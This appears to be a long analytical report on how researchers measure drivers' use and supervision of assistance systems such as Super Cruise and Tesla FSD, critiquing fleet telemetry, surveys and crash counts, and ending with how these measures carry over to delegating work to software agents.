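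The Washington trial found a similar gap with cars already on the market. Drivers used driver assistance for 88% of miles on an assigned interstate route and 43.1% of miles above 40 mph in everyday driving.

Having a trained companion in the car probably also affects how closely participants supervise the system. A participant who reads a magazine in a Level 3 prototype may trust the car, or may trust the professional in the next seat, who has a brake pedal or a hand near the wheel. Questionnaires completed after the drive have the same problem. They are good evidence of whether the ride felt comfortable or the takeover request was clear, but much weaker evidence of what the same person would do when driving alone on a rainy evening after six months with the system.

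Hi-Drive, which followed L3Pilot, addressed the limits on where automation works. This concerns availability, the first part of the formula, and greater availability may not increase use proportionally. If the function in the earlier example became available on 80% of kilometres instead of 60%, and the owner still used it on half of them, the share of all kilometres driven with it would rise from 30% to 40%. If the added kilometres were busy city streets where the owner used it only a tenth of the time, the share would rise only to 32%.

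Recordings of customers' own cars, made without telling drivers when to engage the system, would be needed to show which of these is closer to the truth. None of the European work cited here gives the share of driving handed to Level 2 or Level 3 systems under those conditions, though newer studies may. The euroFOT figure for German buyers, about half of motorway kilometres, is for a function that did not steer.

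## Data sent back by manufacturers' fleets

Carmakers already have much of the evidence that the European projects lacked, because their customers' cars send back data on how people drive when nobody has told them to use the system. These data cover far more driving than any research project could record. But carmakers often don't publish the total amount of driving, which is needed to calculate the share handed over to the system, and the data they publish rarely show what the driver was doing.

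### What a car sends home

OnStar, the connected-car service of General Motors (GM), is the best-documented example. *Field Study of the Level 2 Super Cruise Using Telematics Data*, by LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues, describes how GM and the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI) used it to study 8,893 customers' cars from February 2020 to April 2021, with support from NHTSA. For every ignition cycle (from switching the car on to switching it off), they retrieved the distance driven, a GPS trace, and each hard braking event and change in the state of Super Cruise. The researchers used maps, weather reports and census data to work out the type of road and whether it was raining. They had no video, no sound, no distances to other vehicles and, as with euroFOT's German cars, no information about who was driving.

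Tesla's cars can send more data. For a study of lane changes, Tesla used a trigger, an instruction that made cars report whenever they crossed a lane line with the turn signal on. The cars also have a cabin camera, and Tesla's software can estimate where the driver is looking. Tesla therefore has some information about driver supervision that the GM study lacks, but it publishes only summary counts. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, spent several months auditing the collision data with Tesla, including whether each collision was attributed to the right mode of driving, but other readers can't repeat that check.

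### Super Cruise in 5,829 cars

*Results from a Large-Scale Telematic Field Study of a Level 2 System* (LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues, 2024) describes a second GM study, of 5,829 cars from model year 2021. Over ten months, drivers engaged Super Cruise at least once in 72% of the cars.

| Type of road | Engagements | Engaged miles | Miles per engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited-access | 388,888 | 2,655,061 | 6.8 |
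| Other divided roads | 33,571 | 169,772 | 5.1 |
| All | 422,459 | 2,824,833 | 6.7 |

A few long drives raise these averages. On limited-access roads, the 3,888 engagements longer than 50 miles make up under 1% of all engagements but at least 7% of the engaged miles.

Super Cruise issued 248,883 takeover requests, or one every 11.4 miles. In the first GM study, it issued one every 8.8 minutes, or about every 10 miles at the cars' average speed. MIT's coders found one every 21 miles in borrowed Cadillacs. The definitions probably differ, since GM's includes requests made when a driver takes an exit off the mapped road, and MIT counted only immediate requests. In the first GM study, 58% of requests came at the limits of where Super Cruise can operate, and 24% concerned the driver's attention.

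Drivers received at least one attention reminder in 49% of engagements in the second study. They resolved the problem before it led to a takeover request in 90% of cases. That doesn't mean drivers were inattentive in half of all engagements, because Super Cruise also issued reminders when it wasn't confident that it was tracking the driver's eyes and head. A researcher with cabin video could separate the two causes. (The abstract of the first study gives 57% for reminders, but the body of the paper gives 47% and uses 57% for engagements in which the driver overrode the steering. The abstract probably has the wrong figure.)

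If a driver fails to respond to a takeover request, Super Cruise escalates and locks the driver out until the next ignition cycle. In the second study, lockouts followed 2.1% of requests, or about 5,200. Drivers receive many requests, and in the first study 32% of the cars that used Super Cruise had at least one lockout (LeBlanc, Kiefer and colleagues, 2022, *Large-Scale Telematics-Based L2 Super Cruise Field Evaluation*). In 19 cases in the second study, the car came to a stop in its lane.

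### About 7% of miles in the first GM fleet

In the first study, 2,642 Cadillac CT6s with Super Cruise covered about 24 million miles, 1,721,398 of them (about 7%) with the system engaged. The published results of the second study don't give this share, because they omit the total distance the cars covered.

| Denominator | Share with Super Cruise engaged |
|---|---|
| Miles when the system was ready | 45% |
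| All motorway miles | 18% |
| All miles | about 7% |

The 7% is far below the 34.8% that MIT found for Autopilot in owners' Teslas. Autopilot worked on more roads, and the Tesla owners had volunteered for a study of automation. The GM fleet includes people who never used Super Cruise and may not have cared whether the car had it.

The 45% is a share only of the miles on which Super Cruise was ready. To count as ready, the car had to be centred in its lane with the lane lines detected, and the driver had to have enabled adaptive cruise control. The figure therefore excludes miles driven by people who prefer to do everything by hand, even on suitable roads. The 18% is better evidence of how much suitable driving people handed over, although it includes some motorway miles on which Super Cruise could not have engaged.

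Use of Super Cruise also varied widely. Among cars that engaged it at least once, 54% had it on for more than a tenth of their motorway distance, 14% for more than half and 2% for more than three-quarters. LeBlanc and colleagues write that the median car covered 8,178 miles with Super Cruise engaged. This must be a mistake, because if half the cars had each driven at least that far, their combined distance would be several times the fleet's total of 1.7 million engaged miles. The figure is probably the median distance driven with or without Super Cruise.

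Owners of the newer cars seem to have used Super Cruise about as much as owners of the older ones. Dividing engaged miles by the total number of equipped cars and by the length of each study gives 47 miles per car per month in the first study and 48 in the second. Assuming the newer cars were driven 1,000 miles a month, Super Cruise would have been engaged for about 5% of those miles. The comparison between the studies is rough because some cars may have joined late and the first study covered the first year of the pandemic.

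### The same car on the same road

GM and UMTRI also wanted to know whether people braked hard less often with Super Cruise on. Drivers used the system more in free-flowing traffic, outside cities, at night and in dry weather, so the researchers compared trips with it on and off by the same car over the same stretches of road, at a similar time of day and on similar days of the week.

The second study covered 105,748 matched passes. In typical traffic, when 92% of the driving was free-flowing, braking harder than 2.6 m/s² was 37% less frequent with Super Cruise on. When half of the driving was free-flowing, it was 22% less frequent.

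Matching removes differences between cars and roads, and most of the difference between drivers. It doesn't remove differences in traffic at the time, which may be why a driver left the system off. Without radar data, the researchers inferred traffic from the car's own speed, and they called it free-flowing if the car never fell more than 5 mph below the speed limit. By that rule, a car that braked hard for a hazard on an empty road could be counted as being in slower traffic. Even after matching, median speeds in slower traffic were 0.7 mph higher with Super Cruise on, and LeBlanc and colleagues suggest that drivers chose to use it where traffic was less of an obstacle. That choice could also explain some of the reduction in braking.

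The braking comparison in the first study also left out what happened after an engagement, as LeBlanc, Kiefer and colleagues acknowledge. If a driver spots a hazard and brakes, Super Cruise turns off, and the hard braking may come just after the engagement has ended. The comparison could therefore make it look as if Super Cruise had avoided hard braking that the driver had to do.

The third GM study was to cover 10,000 model year 2025 cars with a version of Super Cruise that also works on undivided roads and changes lanes by itself. The 2024 presentation lists the study as scheduled, and none of the later announcements cited here gives its results. UMTRI (2026) describes a different project with GM, which matched equipment lists for about 12 million vehicles with over 700,000 police-reported crashes. This can show whether cars with a feature crash less often, but not how much their drivers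 use it. GM (2026) also announced that customers have driven 1 billion hands-free miles in nearly 750,000 Super Cruise vehicles. That averages about 1,300 miles per vehicle over its life so far, but the announcement gives no total mileage for comparison.

### Tesla's miles by type of road

Tesla's dashboard gives mileage with and without FSD (Supervised). The figures below are for North America in 2025 and cover FSD (Supervised) on cars with Hardware 4, a recent version of Tesla's in-car computer, and manual driving in Teslas with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. The last column is calculated from the other two.

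| Road class | FSD (Supervised), million miles | Manual, million miles | FSD share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 1,206 | 11,409 | 9.6% |
| Arterial | 201 | 2,511 | 7.4% |
| Urban collector | 423 | 8,258 | 4.9% |
| Local access | 82 | 2,812 | 2.8% |
| All | 1,912 | 24,990 | 7.1% |

"2025" here means January to October. Tesla uses the same mileage for its braking statistics, which end on 31 October, and the fourth-quarter figures are only about as large as expected for one month.

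Highways' share of FSD miles fell from 73% in the first quarter of 2024 to 62% in October 2025, the clearest sign in the data that people now hand over driving in towns. Tesla attributes the shift to a major software release at the end of 2024. Total FSD mileage also grew about 4.5-fold from 2024 to 2025, but that could be because more cars had the feature as well as because drivers used it more.

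The last column of the table doesn't show how much FSD owners use the system. The manual miles include miles driven in cars whose owners never bought it, while FSD miles in cars with older computers are missing. Tesla also has no separate category for ordinary Autopilot, so it is unclear whether Autopilot miles are counted as manual or left out.

Tesla's lane-change study, on the same dashboard, has a better denominator. It covers only Hardware 4 cars whose owners had opted in to FSD, and counts lane changes made both with the system on and in manual driving. Between 6 October and 26 November 2025, FSD was on for 163 million of the 269 million lane changes on highways (61%) and 214 million of the 608 million on other roads (35%).

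Among owners who had opted in, FSD therefore accounted for 61% of highway lane changes, compared with 9.6% of highway miles in the wider fleet. The two figures differ mostly because they cover different sets of cars, but lane changes are also an imperfect substitute for miles. If FSD changes lanes twice as often per mile as these drivers do, its share of highway miles would be about 43%, and if it does so half as often, about 75%. Tesla also counted only lane changes made with the turn signal on, which excludes those where drivers didn't signal and so raises FSD's share. Even so, the figures suggest that people who have FSD enabled use it for a large part of their highway driving.

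### Attention reminders before lane changes

Tesla also counted how often drivers had received an attention reminder in the seven seconds before FSD changed lanes. This happened in 2.5% of 513 million lane changes in North America. In 0.6%, drivers had received a reminder specifically to look at the road. Tesla concludes that drivers "remain highly attentive".

A seven-second window makes reminders look rarer than they are. If reminders come at random and have nothing to do with the timing of lane changes, then

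**average time between reminders = 7 seconds ÷ −ln(1 − 0.025) ≈ 4.6 minutes**

A driver who gets a reminder every four or five minutes would thus produce the same 2.5%. The assumption may be wrong, because drivers might pay more attention when the car signals a lane change. But a low percentage in a short window isn't evidence that reminders are rare in general. The percentage also depends on how long Tesla lets a driver look away before the car issues a reminder, so more lenient monitoring would lower it without any change in drivers' behaviour.

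In Europe, Tesla compared where drivers looked before lane changes when using FSD and when driving manually. In the five seconds before a change to the right, 91.8% of drivers using FSD looked at least once at a mirror, a side window or the central screen, compared with 81.4% in manual driving. For changes to the left, the figures were 92.4% and 90.7%. Tesla calls this strong evidence against complacency. However, these were engineering drivers trained by Tesla, and any glance at the central screen counted as a safety check, regardless of what the driver was looking at on it.

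### What Tesla says it cannot control for

Tesla compares FSD with manual driving within each class of road and each period. It acknowledges that it doesn't control for traffic, weather, road surface, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that any of these could affect when drivers engage the system. It describes the results as observational associations rather than estimates of cause and effect.

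That description is fair, and the GM studies show that the omission matters. In the second study, the odds of engaging Super Cruise were about twice as high in fully free-flowing traffic as when only half the driving was free-flowing, and 1.67 times as high in dry weather as in moderate rain. If Tesla drivers make similar choices, FSD is used in easier conditions than manual driving, even on the same class of road. Elsewhere on the page, Tesla describes driving with FSD as "demonstrably safer than manual driving", which is a stronger claim than its own caveat supports.

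### Why 8.9% is not a measure of use in Europe

FSD (Supervised) reached European customers in April 2026, first in the Netherlands and then in Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium. *Europe* (Alvarez, 2026), a report on the trade site EVwire, repeats figures for 10 April to 26 July that Tesla's regional division posted on X.

| | FSD (Supervised) | Manual with active safety | FSD share of the two |
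|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 41.9 million km | 429.3 million km | 8.9% |
| Other roads | 23.8 million km | 514.5 million km | 4.4% |

The 8.9% in the first row depends partly on how much of the highway driving was in cars that had FSD, because the manual total probably includes many cars without it. If cars with FSD covered a fifth of the highway kilometres, their drivers had it engaged for about 44% of that distance. If they covered a tenth, the figure would be 89%. The published totals are compatible with either. Tesla may also have counted as manual the kilometres driven before approval in countries that approved the system late, when drivers there could not use it.

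Tesla claims 5.2 times fewer collisions with FSD, but part of that difference similarly comes from where people used the system. Highways, where collisions are rarer, accounted for 64% of the FSD distance but only 45% of the manual distance. FSD cars had six collisions, none of them on highways. At the manual collision rates for each type of road, the same distance would have produced about 26, or 4.3 times as many. This comparison still doesn't account for traffic or weather.

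### Crashes that telemetry misses

The crash counts in fleet data are incomplete too. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), which explains the agency's investigation of Autopilot, reports that Tesla is unaware of some crashes involving the system, including severe ones. A car can report a crash only if it has a mobile connection and its antenna is undamaged. Tesla also mostly receives data on crashes that set off airbags, seat-belt pretensioners or another explosive restraint, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. NHTSA found crashes with Autopilot engaged that Tesla's telemetry had missed.

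These gaps matter most when a company compares its own cars with everyone else's. Tesla's *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2024) reports one crash per 4.85 million miles with Autopilot in late 2022, against one per 652,000 miles for the United States as a whole. If the national figure covers police-reported crashes of all kinds, counting only the 18% with airbag deployments would change it to one per 3.6 million miles and reduce Autopilot's advantage from 7.4 times to 1.3. This conversion is crude, and would also imply that Teslas driven without Autopilot crash over twice as often as the average car, so the definitions must differ in other ways too. Comparing Teslas driven with and without Autopilot is more reliable, provided that telemetry misses the same proportion of crashes in both cases.

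NHTSA also used Tesla's logs and video from the cars' cameras to study how well drivers supervised Autopilot. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. In 82% of the 135 incidents where investigators could identify the driver's response, the driver didn't brake or braked less than a second before the crash. This is strong evidence that some Autopilot users weren't watching the road, but the data can't be used to estimate how common this was, because every case ended in a crash.

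NHTSA investigators set aside about half of 956 reported crashes because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated (*Autopilot System Driver Controls*, 2024). Tesla had recalled the cars in December 2023 to strengthen their warnings, and accepted in its recall report that the controls might not be enough to prevent misuse.

In the documents cited here, Tesla does not reply directly to the criticism of its telemetry. It first published its defence of its crash rates in December 2023, four months before NHTSA published the findings. In a separate investigation of FSD crashes in glare, fog and dust, Tesla has since acknowledged to investigators that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).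 NHTSA believes Tesla may have under-reported these crashes as a result.

### When the company defines the count

Even with complete data, the number of crashes counted as involving the system depends on the definition used. Tesla includes a crash if FSD was active at any time in the five seconds before it. In a letter to NHTSA published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two US senators object that the agency's own reporting order uses 30 seconds, and that a driver may switch the system off just before a crash the system has caused.

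NHTSA's Autopilot data allow a rough test of a five-second rule. The agency found 55 crashes in which the driver seemed to have switched off the steering by accident, and 43 of them happened within five seconds. The rule would therefore catch most of these crashes but could miss up to 12, or 22%. A longer window could include crashes for which the driver was entirely responsible, since a car at 65 mph travels about 870 metres in 30 seconds. Publishing the count for both windows would show readers how much the choice matters.

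The senators also object that manufacturers don't have to report how far their cars have driven, so nobody can calculate crash rates from the federal crash reports. In *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, NHTSA's Espeland (2026) presents descriptive statistics from these reports but is careful to make no claims about safety.

California's disengagement reports raise the same issue with self-driving test cars. Companies have had to report when the technology failed or when safety required the test driver to take over. The second category depends on the company's judgement, so a company can improve its figure by defining it more narrowly. Suppose two companies each drive 10,000 miles and their test drivers take over 100 times. One decides that 10 of these takeovers were necessary for safety, and the other decides that 40 were. The first would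 report one disengagement per 1,000 miles and the second would report one per 250, even if their cars had performed identically.

### Manufacturer and independent data compared

| | Tesla's dashboard | GM and UMTRI's OnStar studies | MIT's recordings of Tesla owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Tesla, with an audit of collision data by RDW | GM and its university partner | MIT and members of its consortium |
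| Definitions | Set by Tesla | Set by GM and UMTRI | Set by researchers, who had to interpret the car's signals |
| Engaged miles | 1.9 billion in ten months | 1.7 million and 2.8 million | About 112,500 |
| View of the driver | Counts of reminders, and gaze for trained drivers | Counts of reminders | Video |
| Interest in the result | Tesla is seeking regulatory approval | GM sells the system and co-wrote the studies | Companies are members of the consortium |

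The scale of carmakers' data helps in studying rare events and comparing roads, and it largely avoids the bias of recruiting enthusiasts. It doesn't correct for drivers choosing to use assistance on easy miles, which would affect 2 billion miles as much as 2 million. Video of a few dozen drivers is still more informative about how well they supervise the system than any number of reminders to pay attention. The best design would measure use with telemetry from the whole fleet, and attention with video recorded with consent from a random sample of it.

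Manufacturers' incentives are a reason to check their figures rather than dismiss them. GM reported several unflattering results, including the low share of motorway miles and lockouts in a third of the cars that used the system. Tesla itself published the mileage tables that show the weakness of its denominators.

Researchers could measure use without video or trade secrets if they had the miles driven in each mode by cars with the feature enabled, broken down by road type, and the spread between cars. NHTSA has asked Tesla for much of this data. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent in July, requests monthly mileage since July 2024 for FSD, Autopilot, cruise control and manual driving, and a list of cars that had an active FSD subscription on 1 June 2026. Tesla's answer may never become public. When Tesla responded to questions about Autopilot in 2022, it asked for confidential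 treatment of all nine responses in full, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Responses to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2022), and the agency released no public version.

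## Surveys and interviews with drivers

Researchers can ask drivers why they switched FSD off and what they had expected it to do next, which even a complete record of their driving wouldn't show. They can also question people who would never accept a camera in the car, and survey hundreds of owners for less than it costs to instrument a few dozen cars. But drivers may forget what they did, misunderstand the question or be unwilling to admit the truth.

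### Why Tesla owners switch the system off

Two researchers in Delft analysed interviews with 103 Autopilot users for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* Of these users, 82% also had FSD Beta, the early version of FSD (Supervised) that Tesla had offered in the United States and Canada since October 2020. In the Zoom interviews, participants read the questions on their own screens and moved on when they were ready, so the interviewer had little influence on the answers. The paper uses the answers to two of the questions, on why drivers disengage each system and when the systems disengage themselves.

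The first author sorted the answers using an existing list of causes, adding categories for answers that didn't fit. She kept only reasons mentioned at least five times. The results don't include how many people gave each reason, so they show the range of reasons but not which are most common. The last column below suggests what a recording might show for each reason.

| Reason | Example from the interviews | What a recording might show |
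|---|---|---|
| Expected failure | Braking for slowing traffic, though the car would probably have stopped | Early braking and no danger |
| Discomfort | Taking over in bends because the car "doesn't drive like me" | A takeover on an ordinary bend |
| Other road users | Taking over so as not to annoy the driver behind | A takeover with a clear road ahead |
| Passengers | A wife who refuses to ride with FSD Beta on | No use on family trips |
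| Tiredness | Driving by hand because supervising FSD Beta takes too much effort | A tired person driving manually |
| New software | Testing an update on a familiar road, then waiting for the next one | A burst of use, then none |

Other people's reactions are the hardest of these to identify from a recording. Some drivers felt embarrassed when FSD Beta hesitated at a junction or signalled for a lane change it didn't make. Others took over because they expected someone behind to get angry. A coder who sees only the road ahead and the driver's hands would probably label such a takeover "unclear" or count it as a preference for manual driving.

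The answers about tiredness contrast with the behaviour of the Utah commuters, who tended to use automation on undemanding roads where they were already at risk of fatigue. Both findings can be true, because supervising FSD Beta in town takes more effort than supervising lane centring on an empty motorway. A recording of a tired driver with the system off wouldn't show whether tiredness was the reason.

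The paper's definition of disengagement is wider than the one used for recordings, because it includes not switching the system on at all. A driver who leaves the system off because their wife objects may produce no disengagements to code in a recording. The paper also counts harsh, unexpected braking as a disengagement by the system, but some of the drivers it quotes say they switched Autopilot off themselves after the car braked.

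Drivers are less reliable at explaining why the system disengaged. They mentioned speeding, snow on the cameras and missing lane lines, but also "random" disengagements that they couldn't explain. The car's data would be better evidence of the cause. Drivers also can't know what would have happened if they hadn't stepped in, and the researchers acknowledge that some takeovers may have been unnecessary.

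The participants came from online forums and social media; 91% were men and 30% were engineers. They were probably as enthusiastic as the owners in MIT's recordings, though they complained freely.

### Comfortable without watching the road

*Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2023) reports an IIHS survey of 604 owners of vehicles with GM's Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist 1.0 or Tesla's Autopilot, conducted from January to November 2021. The researchers excluded 256 owners who never or almost never used their system, so the results describe regular users.

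| | Super Cruise | ProPILOT Assist | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable letting the car drive without watching the road | 53% | 12% | 42% |
| Look away for more than a few seconds, system on | 54% | 22% | 44% |
| Look away for more than a few seconds, system off | 12% | 10% | 19% |
| Consider texting safe, system on | 60% | 14% | 32% |
| Consider texting safe, system off | 2% | 2% | 3% |
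| Interviewed by phone | 90% | 50% | 33% |

(The rows on looking away give the share of drivers who said they did so at least sometimes.)

The first row is the survey's best-known result. Mueller and colleagues asked whether people ever felt comfortable letting the car drive itself without their supervision and, if so, on what kind of road. Someone who had felt that way once, on an empty interstate, could truthfully say yes. Of the Super Cruise users who said yes, 95% named free-flowing traffic on limited-access highways. The abstract describes the result in stronger terms, as being comfortable treating the systems as self-driving, and Automotive Fleet's *Partial Automation Prompts Multitasking in Early Adopters* (2022) changed that to "fully self-driving".

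Feeling comfortable looking away from the road is also different from doing it. A Super Cruise driver may be happy to ignore the road but look up because the car's camera triggers a reminder, while a ProPILOT driver may text despite thinking it dangerous. About 23 of the 106 Super Cruise users who said yes also named low-speed local roads, where Super Cruise didn't work, so they can't have been describing what they did with it there.

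Some of the answers about behaviour contradict each other. In the Super Cruise group, 38% said they groomed themselves at least sometimes with the system on, and 9% said they did with it off. These answers imply that at least 29% do it more often with the system on, but only 11% said so when asked directly. In the Autopilot group, 6% said they slept at least sometimes while driving with the system off. Most of these drivers probably misread the question or answered carelessly.

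The survey is good evidence that many regular users misunderstand their role. It can't show how often they act on that misunderstanding, and Mueller and colleagues say they weren't trying to estimate how common the behaviours were. It also can't separate the effects of the systems' design from differences between the people who buy them. The Super Cruise group was much older than the Autopilot group, and more of its members answered by phone.

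### Do Autopilot owners drive more?

Driver assistance may also change how much people drive. *A Quantitative Investigation into the Impact of Partially Automated Vehicles* (Hardman, Chakraborty and Kohn, 2021) surveyed Californian owners of plug-in cars in November 2019. Of 628 Autopilot users, 36% said it had led them to do more long-distance travel, and 10% said it had led them to do more local travel. The paper also estimated that Autopilot adds 4,884 miles a year.

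That estimate comes from propensity score matching, which tries to imitate an experiment when researchers can't decide at random who gets a system. It works in three steps:

1. Estimate each Tesla owner's probability of having Autopilot from characteristics such as age, income, commute, type of neighbourhood and attitudes. This probability is the propensity score.
2. Match each owner with the two owners in the other group whose scores are closest. The same owner can serve as a match several times.
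3. Average the differences in annual mileage between the matched owners.

The 4,884 miles is the estimated difference between all Tesla owners having Autopilot and none having it, with a 95% confidence interval of 411 to 9,357 miles. For the people who had Autopilot, the estimate is 4,680 miles, and the interval, from −1,125 to 10,485, includes zero. The study therefore did not find that Autopilot users drive 4,884 more miles because of it. *Estimating the Impact of Partial Automation on Vehicle Miles Traveled in California* (Hardman, Tal and Chakraborty, 2022) instead gives a range of 4,059 to 4,971 miles. This range probably reflects different versions of the model, because it is far too narrow to be the statistical uncertainty.

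Part of the uncertainty may come from a shortage of Teslas without Autopilot. The comparison used 724 owners. If they included all 628 Autopilot users, only 96 were left to match them with, and each of the 96 would have been matched about 13 times on average.

A more serious weakness is that matching can only balance characteristics the researchers measured. Suppose people who regularly visit distant relatives drive 12,000 extra miles a year, and they make up 40% of Autopilot owners but only 15% of the matched owners without it. That alone would make Autopilot owners average 3,000 more miles a year, even if Autopilot had no effect on anyone's travel. Matching also left some measured differences between the groups, including in access to free charging, which gives people a reason to drive more.

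The estimate that Autopilot owners drive an average of 4,680 extra miles looks too high given the drivers' own answers. If only the 36% who reported more long-distance travel had increased their mileage, they would have to average 13,000 extra miles each. Including the 10% who reported more local travel, and assuming no overlap between the groups, the average would still be over 10,000. Either many owners don't notice how much more they drive, or most of the 4,680 miles has another cause. Some increase is plausible, since people who find long drives less tiring may take more of them.

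### When assistance adds trips

If assistance leads people to drive more, the share of miles engaged combines two kinds of driving: miles they would have driven anyway and handed over, and miles they would not have driven at all. The first kind can be separated out if the added miles are known:

**share of original miles handed over = (assisted miles − assisted added miles) ÷ (all miles − added miles)**

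A hypothetical Tesla is driven 15,000 miles a year with Autopilot on for 34.8% of them, the share in MIT's recordings. Autopilot would be on for 74% of any added miles, the share the Californians reported for their longest trip of the year.

| Miles added by Autopilot | Share of all miles engaged | Share of original miles handed over |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.8% | 34.8% |
| 411 | 34.8% | 33.7% |
| 4,884 | 34.8% | 15.9% |

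The recorded share is the same in every row. If the true effect is near the bottom of the confidence interval, the added trips hardly matter. With the central estimate, the share of the original driving that the driver handed over is less than half the recorded share.

A trial like euroFOT, with a control group added, could help to settle this by comparing total mileage with and without the system.

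### Reported use against recorded use

Researchers could check survey answers by asking drivers in an instrumented study how much they use the system and comparing their answers with the recordings. Such a comparison may exist for the share of miles driven with the system on, but none of the studies cited here makes it, so they don't show how large the error in reported use is.

The closest comparison of reported and recorded behaviour in the same people comes from euroFOT. Its German drivers did not report any change in their habits, although their recorded use of adaptive cruise control rose by 31%.

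Comparisons between different groups of people point both ways:

| Measure | Reported | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Super Cruise lockouts | 44% of regular users recalled at least one | 32% of GM's cars that used the system had at least one |
| Autopilot reminders | 16% of regular users did not report ever receiving one | One every three or four miles in borrowed Model 3s |
| Trips with Level 2 in use | 65% among Californian users of makes other than Tesla | 7.2% in Virginia Tech's Subarus |

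The lockout figures are reasonably close. They may differ because some drivers in the survey had owned their cars for longer than GM's study lasted, and a few counted ordinary disengagements as lockouts. The gap in reminders seems more likely to come from drivers forgetting them or not counting a silent flashing message as an alert, although the cars and software also differed.

The ninefold gap in trips is probably due more to what people think of as a trip. The Californians answered on a scale from "never" to "every trip", and few would have been thinking of a half-mile drive to the shops. Half of the trips Virginia Tech recorded were shorter than that. The Californian figure also covers only people who said they used both speed control and steering, while the Subaru figure includes every car.

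Drivers may not know which functions their cars have. Of 652 Californians with systems from other makers, 340 said they used only adaptive cruise control, although most of the systems could also steer. Hardman and colleagues couldn't tell whether these drivers had chosen not to use the steering or were unaware of it.

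## Which driving measures carry over to software agents

A software agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a terminal, a browser or a file system. A programmer who tells one to fix a bug hands over work somewhat as a driver hands over steering, and can then watch, step in or do something else. Companies that sell agents log what happens, as carmakers do. Most published data concern coding agents, particularly Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic.

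Driving measures that count events, such as interruptions, carry over to software agents fairly well once researchers redefine the events. Measures of the share of work handed over carry over badly because a task is not a fixed unit like a mile. Measures of attention also carry over badly because people can check an agent's work after it has finished.

### Levels borrowed from driving

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted SAE's levels of driving automation to software agents in 2025, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). At level 1 of their scale, the system does a single automated task, and at level 5 it does everything without oversight. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for operating undersea equipment remotely. It takes its own levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025).

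Feng and colleagues define five levels by the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares planning and tasks with the agent, and a consultant gives preferences while the agent leads. An approver steps in only for obstacles and consequential actions, and an observer can only watch or switch the agent off. Like SAE's levels, these describe a system's design, not how people behave. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step.

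Feng and colleagues also propose a test in which a standby user gives the agent more and more help until it passes a set of tasks. This would show how much help an agent needs, whereas a naturalistic study records how much people give. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* describes a method even further from everyday use, because it scores the code that runs an agent without executing that code.

*From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021) calls it a common misconception that SAE's levels apply to the whole vehicle. Similarly, a single level for Claude Code would hide most of what researchers want to know, because the same person may approve every command in one session and none in the next.

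*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls one-dimensional levels of automation, including SAE's, misleading and proposes a framework in which human control and automation can both be high. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that levels based on roles don't account for how demanding each role is. An approver, for example, has to judge each decision as an expert would while keeping track of the agent's plan and earlier actions.

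### The measures compared

| Driving measure | Closest observable in agent use | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| Share engaged | Share of tasks, hours or decisions handed to an agent | Tasks vary in size, and several agents can run at once |
| Eligible conditions | Tasks for which the agent has the tools, permissions and ability | Ability is hard to know beforehand and changes with each model |
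| Who ends the assisted stretch | Interruptions by the user, and pauses by the agent | The agent often resumes the work afterwards |
| Attention | Whether the user reads and tests the work | Checking can come much later, and looking is not evaluating |
| Reminders | Permission prompts | A prompt stops the agent and asks for a decision |
| Near-misses | Harmful actions that someone blocks or reverses in time | There is no physical measure of how close the harm came |

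The distinction between installed, available and engaged carries over well to software agents. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) uses four nested layers: what AI can do, what people can get access to, what they use, and what they commit to AI. It measures the last from descriptions of agents that people have configured for their work. But people may never use an agent they have configured, just as a driver may never switch on a car's lane centring. Outsiders can look for actual use in public code, where coding agents often leave traces such as a line in a commit message (the note that accompanies a saved change), but users can disable these traces, according to *Agentic Much?* (2026).

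Eligible conditions are much harder to define for software agents than for cars, because no equivalent of a map of motorways shows which tasks an agent can do. Benchmarks are a poor substitute. In February 2026, Anthropic cited an estimate by the research organisation METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, only 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic concluded that people give models less latitude than they can handle. That may be true, but the comparison can't show by how much, because METR's figure is the time a person would need and Anthropic's is the time the agent took. If an agent finishes a five-hour task in 20 minutes, its short working time doesn't mean that it was given less than it could handle.

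### One week, 60% or 30%

Suppose a programmer completes 50 tasks in a 40-hour week and delegates 30 of them to software agents. At least one agent is working during 12 of those hours. The programmer spends 20 minutes writing the request and checking the result for each delegated task, and 90 minutes on each of the other 20 tasks.

| Measure | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks delegated | 30 of 50 (60%) | How often does the programmer choose to give a task to an agent? |
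| Hours with an agent active | 12 of 40 (30%) | For how much of the working week is an agent doing something? |
| Programmer's time on delegated tasks | 10 of 40 hours (25%) | How much of the programmer's own effort do these tasks still take? |

None of these figures shows how much of the week's work the programmer handed over. The delegated tasks make up a third of the work (15 of 45 hours) if each would have taken half an hour by hand, but two-thirds (60 of 90 hours) if each would have taken two hours. Researchers can directly compare miles driven with and without assistance, but they can only estimate how long a delegated task would have taken the programmer.

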